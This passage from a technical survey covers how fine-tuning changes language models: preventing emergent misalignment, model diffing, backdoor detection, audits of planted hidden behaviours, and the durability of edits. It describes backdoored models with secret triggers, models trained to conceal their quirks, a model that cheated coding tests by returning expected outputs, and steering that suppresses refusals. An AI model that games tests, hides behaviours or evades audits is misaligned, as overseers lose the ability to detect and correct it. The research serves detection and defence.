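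The random control is weaker than it looks because four random directions out of 5,120 contain less than a thousandth of a typical activation, and the persona directions contain much more. Removing four other directions that the model uses heavily might also have disrupted the training, but Nadaf didn't test this.

The removal also eliminated the behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The fine-tuned model gave bad financial advice on 90% of the relevant test questions without the removal, and on none with it. A model that had learned nothing from the data would have produced the same two zeros. Before the experiment, Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points on the drop in bad financial advice, and therefore counts the result as a failure.

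The loss is hard to interpret because Nadaf scored bad financial advice on the same alignment scale as general misalignment. Anything that made all the answers more aligned would therefore lower both. The removal may have prevented the bad advice from spreading to other topics, or it may have left the model unable to play a reckless adviser at all.

### Weight constraints and later edits

A developer might expect the same result from constraining the weights instead of the activations. Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream, and removed the persona subspace from every gradient $G$ of the LoRA factor that determines their output:

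$$G' = (I - UU^\top)\,G,$$

where the columns of $U$ span the persona subspaces of the three layers together. No update could then write along the persona directions. It made no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned against 26.7% without the constraint.

The likely reason is that a weight change can strengthen the persona indirectly. An early layer can write something in a permitted direction, and later layers can turn it into persona activity. Removing the persona from the activations blocks it at those layers wherever it came from. The two experiments don't match exactly, because the activation experiment trained more kinds of matrix, but each had its own control.

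Nadaf also tried to remove the misalignment after training, using three edits to the weights:

- **Separating two abilities.** Nadaf looked for a part of the bad behaviour that was distinct from the ability to portray a bad writer, so as to remove only that part. The edit reduced the ability to portray one more than it reduced the broad misalignment.
- **Subtracting the persona from the weight change.** The persona component made up only 0.3% of what fine-tuning had changed, and subtracting it brought no reliable improvement.
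- **Removing the persona directions from the matrices that write to the stream.** When Nadaf then steered the edited model towards the persona, misalignment began at the same strength as in the unedited model. Extracting the persona again recovered about 97% of it inside the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

All three edits used the persona directions from the activations to choose which weights to change, but fine-tuning had concentrated its changes in a different set of weight directions. Nadaf didn't try to edit those directions afterwards, so the failures are evidence only against this way of choosing an edit.

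Removing the persona from the activations of an already misaligned model worked better, but it only lowered the rate from 27.9% to 17.7%. Removing a random subspace left the rate at 28.2%. The persona seems to have been necessary for the misalignment to form, but once it had formed, the model could express much of it without the persona.

### What the first training step predicts

The same study tested whether a developer could see the misalignment coming. For each of a set of questions unrelated to the training data, Nadaf took one misaligned answer $a^+$ and one aligned answer $a^-$ of similar length, and calculated the margin

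$$M = \log P(a^+) - \log P(a^-).$$

The margin rises when the misaligned answer becomes more probable relative to the other. The first step of the usual training algorithm moves every weight by the same small amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. If $g$ is the gradient of the training loss, the step has direction $-\text{sign}(g)$, and the margin changes at the rate

$$R = \nabla M \cdot \big(-\text{sign}(g)\big).$$

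Suppose a model has two weights and $\nabla M = (2, -1)$. A dataset with loss gradient (−0.3, 0.1) gives a first step of (1, −1), so $R = 3$. A second dataset, with gradient (−0.3, −0.1), gives a first step of (1, 1), so $R = 1$. Both steps make the misaligned answer more likely, but the first raises its likelihood three times as fast.

Nadaf computed $R$ for insecure code and for the same code with a request that made it educational. The insecure version had the higher value on 69% of the groups of questions, but the average difference was only about 7% of the value the two versions shared. Nadaf then ran the training and, at six points between steps 20 and 375, measured how far the margins had moved. The correlation between these movements and the first-step values was between 0.77 and 0.80 at all six points.

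These values, computed before any weight has changed, are a strong predictor of which questions will move but a poor predictor of which datasets are dangerous. The values from one dataset predicted the movement caused by the other nearly as well as the other's own values did. A first step on harmless chat also pushed towards the misaligned answers more directly than a first step on insecure code did, so a developer who used the first step to screen datasets might reject the harmless one. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, which was no worse than the 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the educational version.

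### Keeping the skill and losing the side effect

A constraint on training is useful only if the model still learns what the developer wants to teach it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced a method like Nadaf's activation removal, called concept ablation fine-tuning. As Drake and Eberstadt and Nadaf describe it, the developer follows these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, side effects included.
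2. Compare its activations with the original model's. Find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.
3. Interpret the candidates and choose those that represent unwanted concepts.
4. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it again on the same data, projecting the chosen directions out of the activations throughout.
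5. Switch the projection off and use the model normally.

This method, using directions from principal component analysis, cut the misalignment caused by insecure code roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It takes more work in advance than Nadaf's, because the developer has to train the model twice and interpret the directions in between. Finding Nadaf's directions takes only the original model and some prompts, but somebody has to suspect that a reckless persona is the problem. Comparing models before and after training could reveal a side effect that nobody had thought of.

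Drake and Eberstadt tested a simpler version on their 32-billion-parameter model, removing a single persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code. Afterward, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model kept most of its narrow habit, writing insecure code at a rate of 8.0% against 10.4%. This method reduced misalignment less completely than Nadaf's, but it preserved far more of the narrow habit.

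The difference may come from the task. A judge can recognise insecure code without deciding whether its writer is malicious, but reckless financial advice is itself an example of the behaviour Nadaf was trying to prevent. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because its models were also trained on bad advice and kept giving it without becoming broadly misaligned.

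They used a penalty in place of a complete removal. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, they selected 20 sparse autoencoder features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For a feature that rises with misalignment, with value $z$ during training and $z_0$ in the original model on the same text, they added to the training loss

$$\lambda\,\max(0,\; z - z_0)^2.$$

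If the feature was at 1 in the original model and fine-tuning raises it to 3, the penalty is $4\lambda$. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.5, there is no penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies only when fine-tuning lowers them below their original value.

The table compares the three constraints for which both the benefit and the drawback are known. Drake and Eberstadt's figures compare removing the persona with removing a random direction, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu's are averages over six kinds of training data.

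| Study | Constraint during training | Broad misalignment | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Remove four directions at each of three layers | 27.7% → 0.0% | 90% → 0% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Remove one direction in late layers | 5.1% → 2.0% | 10.4% → 8.0% |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Penalise 20 features at one layer | reduced by 93% | reduced by 4% |

The penalty has the best balance in the table, but when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one didn't stop it. They then searched again and found other features at the same layer that could also control misalignment. Penalising those as well kept the rate lower, so the model had apparently learned the same behaviour through different features. Nadaf's complete removal held through a second pass, but that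 was on a different model, and the trained habit was gone.

Developers can also change the training rather than the activations. Drake and Eberstadt added text to their training prompts that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, a technique called *inoculation*. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero, but insecure code also became almost two-thirds less frequent.

A still simpler option is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) found that models usually mastered the task before they became misaligned, and that stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned consistently. But Zhang and colleagues found no training schedule that taught risky financial advice well without also causing broad misalignment. The two results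 may be compatible, because a model can do a task acceptably before it fits the training examples closely.

### When steering during training backfires

Removing a direction and steering against it can have opposite results. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned models on bad medical advice while steering the activations away from the persona. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Both increases appeared in all three repetitions. Random vectors of the same length left the rate unchanged or lowered it.

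They suggest that training compensates for the push. Suppose that fitting the bad advice requires a persona component of 2 and steering subtracts 3. The weights then have to produce 5, and they still produce 5 when the steering stops. Compensating this way doesn't help against a projection, which sets the component to zero however large the weights make it.

In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the developer steers the model toward the unwanted persona during training. If steering already supplies the persona, training does not have to change the weights to produce it, and the persona disappears when the steering stops. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared this method with their penalty and found that the penalty gave a better balance between safety and performance on the trained task.

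### Steering a model that training has already damaged

Steering might still counteract unintended learning that has already happened. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data.

They built an honesty direction from the original model, using 50 scenarios in which a system prompt told the model either to admit or to hide a mistake. They then measured how far each token's activation lay along this direction and changed only those below a boundary, instead of adding a constant vector everywhere. One version moves these activations to a fixed target, and the other reflects them across the boundary. With a boundary at 2 and a target at 5, an activation at 1 would move to 5 in the first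 version and to 3 in the second, while an activation at 4 would stay at 4 in both.

On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the original model had an honesty score of 56.3%. Fine-tuning lowered it to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4% with the fixed target and to 74.6% with reflection. The steering direction came from the model before the bad fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning evidently hadn't changed how the model represents honesty enough to make that direction useless.

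The vector seems to make either model more honest rather than reverse the effects of fine-tuning. Steering the undamaged model in the same way raised its score to 81.2% and 75.5%, almost exactly the levels the fine-tuned model reached. The scores also measure only honesty, so a model that honestly recommends a terrible investment could still score well. As a side effect, the fixed-target version reduced this model's general ability, which reflection preserved better.

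Steering also repairs the model only while it is applied, whereas the brief retraining that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o corrected its weights. Steering is more practical when a developer has no suitable examples for retraining or needs a fix immediately.

### What steering can't replace

Avoiding training also means giving up the new abilities it could add. A steering vector can make a model use an ability more or less, but only if the model already has the computation for it. For example, a model that has never seen a programming language invented last month has no direction for that language's grammar. A developer who wants the model to write in that language has to put the grammar in the prompt or train the model on it.

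This limit also appears on ordinary tests. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) built difference-of-means vectors automatically and found no reliable gains on tests of reasoning and knowledge, including questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. A model that gets such a question wrong usually lacks a reasoning step or a fact, and the average difference between right and wrong answers to other questions doesn't supply it.

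More elaborate steering can do better, but it does so through training. The small networks that Adila and colleagues train could learn an unintended rule from their examples, just as a LoRA addition can. Adila and colleagues also got better results from training the steering networks and the weights together than from training either alone, so steering didn't make weight training redundant.

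## Finding what training changed inside a model

Some changes need training, so developers also need to find out how it changed the model. They can test the model's behaviour, but tests miss changes that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's tests, for example, missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Behaviour that depends on a condition is even harder to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. A tester who never mentioned working at Anthropic would see nothing odd. With a *backdoor*, an attacker chooses a secret phrase as the condition. A tester who tries 10,000 of a million equally likely phrases has a 1% chance of finding it.

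*Model diffing* means comparing a model's internals before and after training. The weights that produce a hidden behaviour are present even when no test prompt triggers it, and the comparison removes much of what the two models share. The difference can still be hard to interpret, because full fine-tuning makes small changes to billions of weights.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

One of the simplest methods works surprisingly well. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, assume that the investigator has the original and fine-tuned models but not the training data. They run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they average the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions:

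$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_n)\big), \qquad j = 1,\dots,5.$$

This is a difference of means, like many steering vectors, except that the text stays the same and the model changes.

They turn the difference into words by inserting it into a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself. The model continues the pattern by outputting a word for whatever the inserted vector resembles. They also steer the fine-tuned model with the difference, at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent, while it answers 20 everyday prompts.

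One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on dangerous advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the model with a preference for cats. A GPT-5 agent had to work out what each model's fine-tuning was for. Some agents received the decoded words and steered answers, and others received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Most agents could also send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models side by side.

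| What the agent received | Further prompts allowed | Named the broad goal | Named specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the activation differences, the agent was over twice as good as the chat-only agent at naming the broad goal and over 30 times as good at naming details. A few lucky guesses by the chat-only agent would have changed the second ratio a lot, because it almost never got the details. The standard for naming the broad goal was also low. For a model trained on bad medical advice, recognising either the medical topic or the bad advice was enough. But the agent with the activation differences met that standard for 82% of the models without sending any prompts.

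### Narrow training leaves an unusually clear trace

The method works so well partly because the test models are unusual. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its training loss by leaning towards baking all the time, whatever the text. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues took the fine-tuned model's activations and replaced only the part along the average difference with the original model's:

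$$h' = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{after}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

All three models tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, as we'd expect if the constant shift is a form of overfitting. The third, a Gemma 3 model, also did slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing activations along random differences harmed it about as much.

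If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 about a false fact weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer identified the broad goal on average. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. The 91% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a commercial model after broad training.

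Later work suggests that other things matter besides the amount of ordinary data. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models of about 1 billion parameters each to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and matched how often the models showed each quirk, so that a quirk wouldn't be easier to find just because it was stronger.

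One of their tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracle substantially less accurate in two of eight comparisons and more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four. In the 2025 experiments, mixing had also weakened some models' belief in the false facts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

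Other training choices hid the quirks more reliably. When Szablewski and colleagues included a quirk in the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards, it was usually among the hardest to find. They also trained new models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the new ones, although it was about equally strong in both. A tool's success rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers built the test models.

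### Crosscoders and false new features

An average difference lumps together everything that changed. A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to separate the changes into features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one shared dictionary of features for both models. On a text $x$, each feature $j$ has a single activity level $f_j(x)$ but a separate direction for each model. Leaving out constant terms,

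$$h^{\text{before}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{before}}, \qquad h^{\text{after}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{after}}.$$

If a feature's direction for the original model has length zero, the feature appears to be new. In the original version of the method, however, many of these "new" features weren't new at all. Its training loss includes a penalty, meant to keep few features active, of

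$$f_j(x)\,\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{before}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{after}}\rVert\big)$$

for each feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which this penalty can mislead.

The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the original. A crosscoder that minimises the squared error plus 0.8 times the direction's length will give it a length of 0.6 in the fine-tuned model and zero in the original. Fine-tuning then appears to have created the feature, even though the original model already had it.

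The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. For each unit of activity, one shared feature whose direction has length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2. Two separate features, with lengths (1, 0) and (0, 1), also have a total penalty of 2, so the loss does not favor the shared feature, which is the correct description.

To fix this, Minder and colleagues used a BatchTopK crosscoder, which replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once. Splitting a concept into two features then uses two of the limited places instead of one. They also checked how well each supposedly new feature accounted for the original model's activations. When they compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the new features found by the old method failed this check, while most of those found by the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

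To test whether the features affect behaviour, they then added them to the pretrained model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features that BatchTopK ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while the other half closed only 6%. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as all its features together, so a developer who inspected only the features would miss a lot.

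Narrow fine-tuning has small and rare effects on activations, so a crosscoder can miss them and still reconstruct most activations well. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a loss for the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations and reserved 80% of the features for explaining it. For each of ten fine-tuned models, they found at least one feature that they could link to the trained behaviour by steering with it, while the best older crosscoder succeeded on six. When they compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself, no feature stood out, which suggests that the method doesn't report differences where there are none.

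Some of these features weren't new either. Adding the main feature from the models trained on bad advice also made the original models misbehave, much as Nadaf's persona direction did. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that now activates on different text.

### Monitoring the weights

Researchers can also look for unwanted changes directly in the weights. Fierro and Roger do this with the same weight-space directions they built to steer models. They compute the cosine similarity between the weight change from a round of fine-tuning and the direction for a trait.

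Fierro and Roger used directions for "evil", some built from emergent-misalignment data and others from personality questions. With a few exceptions, similarity to these directions distinguished models fine-tuned on data that causes emergent misalignment from models fine-tuned on control data. They didn't need to find a prompt on which the model misbehaved. But a developer has to choose the trait in advance and gets only a single number, which Fierro and Roger doubt would be much use for deciding what to do.

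*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) looks for changes that nobody has named in advance. A script subtracts the old weights from the new ones, calculates which tokens the change affects most, and lists them on one page. A language model then reads the page alongside a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

In the main test, a secret phrase made a coding model send web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" when the task asked for one ending in ".test". The page listed "invalid" among the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely at the point where the model would write "test". The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and only 7 of 320 clean ones. When the change of address was labeled intentional in the description, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47.

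However, the method has severe limits. The fine-tuned models had only 270 million parameters, and Bulut had designed the page using examples of this kind of backdoor. The reviewer caught none of the backdoors that changed one character of the address and none of the 48 backdoored LoRA additions.

Running the models worked better. Bulut compared the original and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities on six ordinary tasks. From that comparison, the reviewer detected 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 LoRA additions. The backdoor apparently changes the probabilities slightly even when the secret phrase is absent, which a tester who read only the finished answers would miss.

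The weights of a LoRA addition can still reveal that it was poisoned. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that uses only these weights and perfectly separated poisoned from harmless additions in held-out tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Unlike Bulut's method, it has to be trained on examples of poisoned additions. Neither method has been tested against an attacker who knows about it and tries to avoid detection.

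### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In the largest audits, an investigator receives a model with a planted behaviour and tools for finding it. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about what it was.

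With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a second model writes many varied openings, and the altered model continues them as plain text. A similar tool has the altered model write the user's messages. This exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, because the model kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic.

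Tools that look inside the model helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the strongest training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Steering towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

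The agent sometimes reached the wrong answer despite having good evidence. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never guessed that the model was cheating.

These weak results are consistent with the success of activation differences on narrow fine-tuning, because AuditBench's internal tools examine only the altered model. Szablewski and colleagues found that comparing with the original model generally helps, though an outside auditor may not have access to it.

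For the newest of these test suites, described in *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace planted biases that a medical model might plausibly learn from real data: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients. An agent then tried to discover each bias. It did better on models whose general abilities and writing style had stayed closer to the original model's.

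A similar pattern appeared in 19 of the models with harmless quirks. The better a model did on a test of general knowledge, the easier it was to read the quirk from its activations (correlation 0.76). Planting a behaviour can therefore damage a model in ways that make the behaviour harder to find, while training on one narrow topic can make it easier to find, so a tool's score on planted behaviours could be too low or too high. It's still unclear whether the gains carry over to behaviours that arise naturally, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges.

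### Finding a direction is not finding a circuit

An average activation difference is a direction that shows roughly what training pushed the model towards. A feature is more specific, because researchers can look up which texts activate it, as they did for the toxic persona feature. But neither shows how the model computes the behaviour.

To establish a circuit, researchers must identify the components that compute a behaviour and test that claim by changing them. Restoring those components to their state before training should remove the behaviour, while restoring a similar number of other components should not. Steering provides weaker evidence of a circuit. If adding a vector makes a model talk about cakes, the later layers evidently respond to that vector, but the model may normally come to talk about cakes in some other way.

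None of the model-diffing experiments above meets this standard for a circuit that training created. Gupta, Zhang and Jin came closer with the attention heads behind sycophantic answers, but those heads seem to predate assistant training. Developers can currently find signs that training has changed something, and sometimes tell what the change concerns, much more easily than they can find the mechanism.

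### Edits made by someone else

A developer who edits or steers a model knows what changed, but people who receive the model have to look for the change. A steering vector applied at run time isn't stored in the weights, so they would have to inspect the software that runs the model to find it.

Anyone with both the original and edited models can find an edit by subtracting one set of weights from the other. A ROME edit is easy to recognize because only one matrix differs and the difference has rank one. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) showed that the edited information can be recovered from such a weight change. This is a privacy risk if the developer was trying to erase personal data, but it could also help outsiders check what an edit was for.

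Investigators can sometimes recover an edit without the original weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fixed, meaningless input, inserted one edited matrix at a time, and trained other weights in the same layer until the model produced the answer that the edit had introduced. With ROME edits not used in training, the model then produced the new answer 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5 7B, without being given the question.

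To reverse an edit, they split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$\hat W = \sigma_1 u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2v_2^\top + \cdots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$$

They then removed the first few pieces. This works because ROME makes the new answer so strong that the largest pieces contain much of the edit. At the best setting for each model, this method restored the original next token for 94.5% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in Llama 3 8B and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B. The rate is probably lower in Qwen because the edit overlaps less with the largest pieces. Reversing the edits did Llama no further harm on six language tests.

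In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that different edits depend on many of the same weights. Using thousands of edits to different facts, they trained a single mask that sets selected weights in an edited matrix to zero. The mask made the model prefer the old answer again for 68–82% of the edits not used to train it, across three models and two editing methods. Applying the mask before editing cut the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%.

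These two results come closer to a circuit-level test, because removing the same weights can both undo an edit and prevent one. Holmov and colleagues also traced the effect into later layers, where attention gives too much weight to the edited signal. The old fact is still in the model, but the edit overrides it. This may help explain why ROME and MEMIT edits often fail to carry over to related facts.

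Most of these methods rely on knowing roughly how someone made the edit. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) concludes from a preliminary analysis that detectors generalise poorly and that weight edits are hard to reverse without the original model. Some editing methods are also harder to detect than others, and an attacker could choose one of those. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tried to recognise edited facts from a model's activations and output probabilities, and found that one editing method, MALMEN, produced probabilities much closer to those of unedited facts than the other methods did.

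## Whether each kind of change survives further training

Someone may find a change in a model and want to undo it, or may undo it unknowingly while training the model for another purpose.

### Undoing a change on purpose

Switching off a run-time vector restores the original model exactly, though any steered text that stays in the conversation still has an influence. With embedded steering, the strength determines whether a developer can reverse the change from the edited weights alone. Partial removal replaces a matrix $W$ with $(I - a\,dd^\top)W$, where $d$ is the steering direction and $a$ is between 0 and 1. Apart from rounding errors, multiplying the result by

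$$I + \frac{a}{1-a}\,dd^\top$$

restores $W$. At $a = 0.5$, this doubles the component that the edit had halved. At $a = 1$ it can't work, because the edit has set the component to zero and the edited matrix no longer contains any trace of its old value. The developer then needs a record of $d^\top W$, which has only one number for each column of the matrix. Adding $d\,(d^\top W)$ to the edited matrix gives back $W$.

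A ROME edit takes little storage because two vectors describe it completely, whereas full fine-tuning usually requires saving a copy of the whole model.

A record of an edit to a model's weights becomes less useful once someone trains the model further. Subtracting the edit from the retrained weights does not undo what the model learned while the edit was in place, including any adjustments that compensated for it.

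### Steering written into the weights

Glass and colleagues tested whether their edits for suppressing refusals and shortening answers survive further training. They used five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and trained all the weights of each edited version in two ways. The supervised training used about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The reinforcement learning used conversation prompts, and a separate model scored the answers.

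They measured how much of the steering effect remained with a quantity called *preservation*. If $m$ is the refusal rate or the average length of an answer,

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{retrained}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{steered}}}.$$

For example, the smallest Llama model originally refused 97% of harmful requests. Steering cut this to 8%, and supervised training then raised it to 63%. Preservation was therefore (0.97 − 0.63)/(0.97 − 0.08), or 0.38. A value of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means the model returned to its original behaviour. Values above 1 mean that training strengthened the effect.

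The table gives averages over the five models.

| Behaviour | Original | Steered | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Tokens in a brief answer | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Under supervised training, preservation averaged 0.31 for suppressed refusals and 0.73 for brevity. The three Llama models kept all of their brevity, but SOLAR lost all of it and Qwen3 14B kept 0.29. Qwen's brief answers were initially only 31 tokens long, so a change of 10 tokens made a large difference to its score.

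The training data probably explain why refusals returned more than long answers did. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers, or roughly 260, are refusals, while few answers directly counteract brevity. Glass and colleagues didn't vary the number of refusals, so they can't say how many are needed to bring refusals back.

The difference between the two kinds of training is harder to interpret. They used different data, and the reinforcement learning had a tenth of the learning rate and fewer than half as many steps. It also trained only on answers the model wrote itself. A model that refuses 6% of harmful requests produces few refusals to reinforce, which alone might explain why the suppression of refusals lasted.

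The preservation score can also mislead when the later training would have changed the behaviour anyway. In SOLAR, this training raised refusals from 60% to 79% in the unsteered model, while the steered version ended at 62%, so the edit was evidently still suppressing refusals. Yet its preservation score was −0.04, which would suggest that none of the effect had survived.

### How refusals returned while the edit stayed

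Glass and colleagues also measured whether training had reversed the edit itself. The length of the vector $d^\top W$ indicates how strongly a matrix can write along the steering direction, and their *recovery ratio* is the share of the lost length that training restored:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{retrained}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{steered}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{steered}}\rVert}.$$

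If an edit reduces the length from 10 to 0 and further training raises it to 0.1, the recovery ratio is 1%. The ratio averaged 0.4% across all runs, and no run reached 2%. A stricter measure, the fraction of the edit that the training update cancelled, averaged 0.09%. Runs in which more of the behaviour returned did not reliably have higher recovery ratios.

This result is less surprising given how little fine-tuning changed any of the weights. The update was about 1.2% as large as the original weights along the steering direction and about 0.55% along random directions. An update that small couldn't have restored a component that the edit removed, whatever the training data contained.

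Small weight changes can still bring back a behaviour if their effects add up. Suppose a later neuron takes 4,096 numbers from the residual stream as input, each about 1 or −1 on harmful requests. If training shifts each of the neuron's weights by 0.01, up or down, whichever raises its total input, that total rises by about 41. Random shifts of the same size would typically change it by only 0.64. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in ways other than the removed direction, so later layers can learn to trigger a refusal from those differences.

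Glass and colleagues haven't traced which components restored the refusals. Their weight measurements cover only the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. They suspect, but didn't test, that the restored refusals no longer depend on the original direction. If so, repeating the edit wouldn't suppress them again.

An edit to safety behaviour can last longer when the later data don't oppose it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes pruning weights involved in producing harmful answers. After LoRA training on harmless instructions, the pruned Llama 3.1 8B model scored 0.036 for harmfulness, compared with 0.300 for an unpruned model with the same training. Pruning lowered the scores less in Qwen2.5, by 59% at 14 billion parameters and 32% at 32 billion.

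### Factual edits after fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, examined 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They edited facts into models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned the models mainly on commonsense reasoning questions, and tested the facts again. For edits from the question-answering dataset ZsRE, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate by an average of 38% relative to its earlier value. Fine-tuning with LoRA or its variant DoRA reduced it by 29–30%.

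The 38% figure describes no single model well, because the average loss was 4.5% on GPT-J, 35% on GPT-2 XL and 74% on Llama 2. The GPT-2 XL average is close to 38%, but it combines two opposite results, as the success rates for 100 edits show.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
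| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

In half of these rows, LoRA damaged the edits more than full fine-tuning did. Larger batches of edits were often more fragile. With MEMIT on GPT-J, LoRA cut the success rate by 10% for 100 edits and by 31% for 10,000. The subject of the later training also seems to matter. In five of six comparisons, fewer edits still worked after training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, than after training on the commonsense questions.

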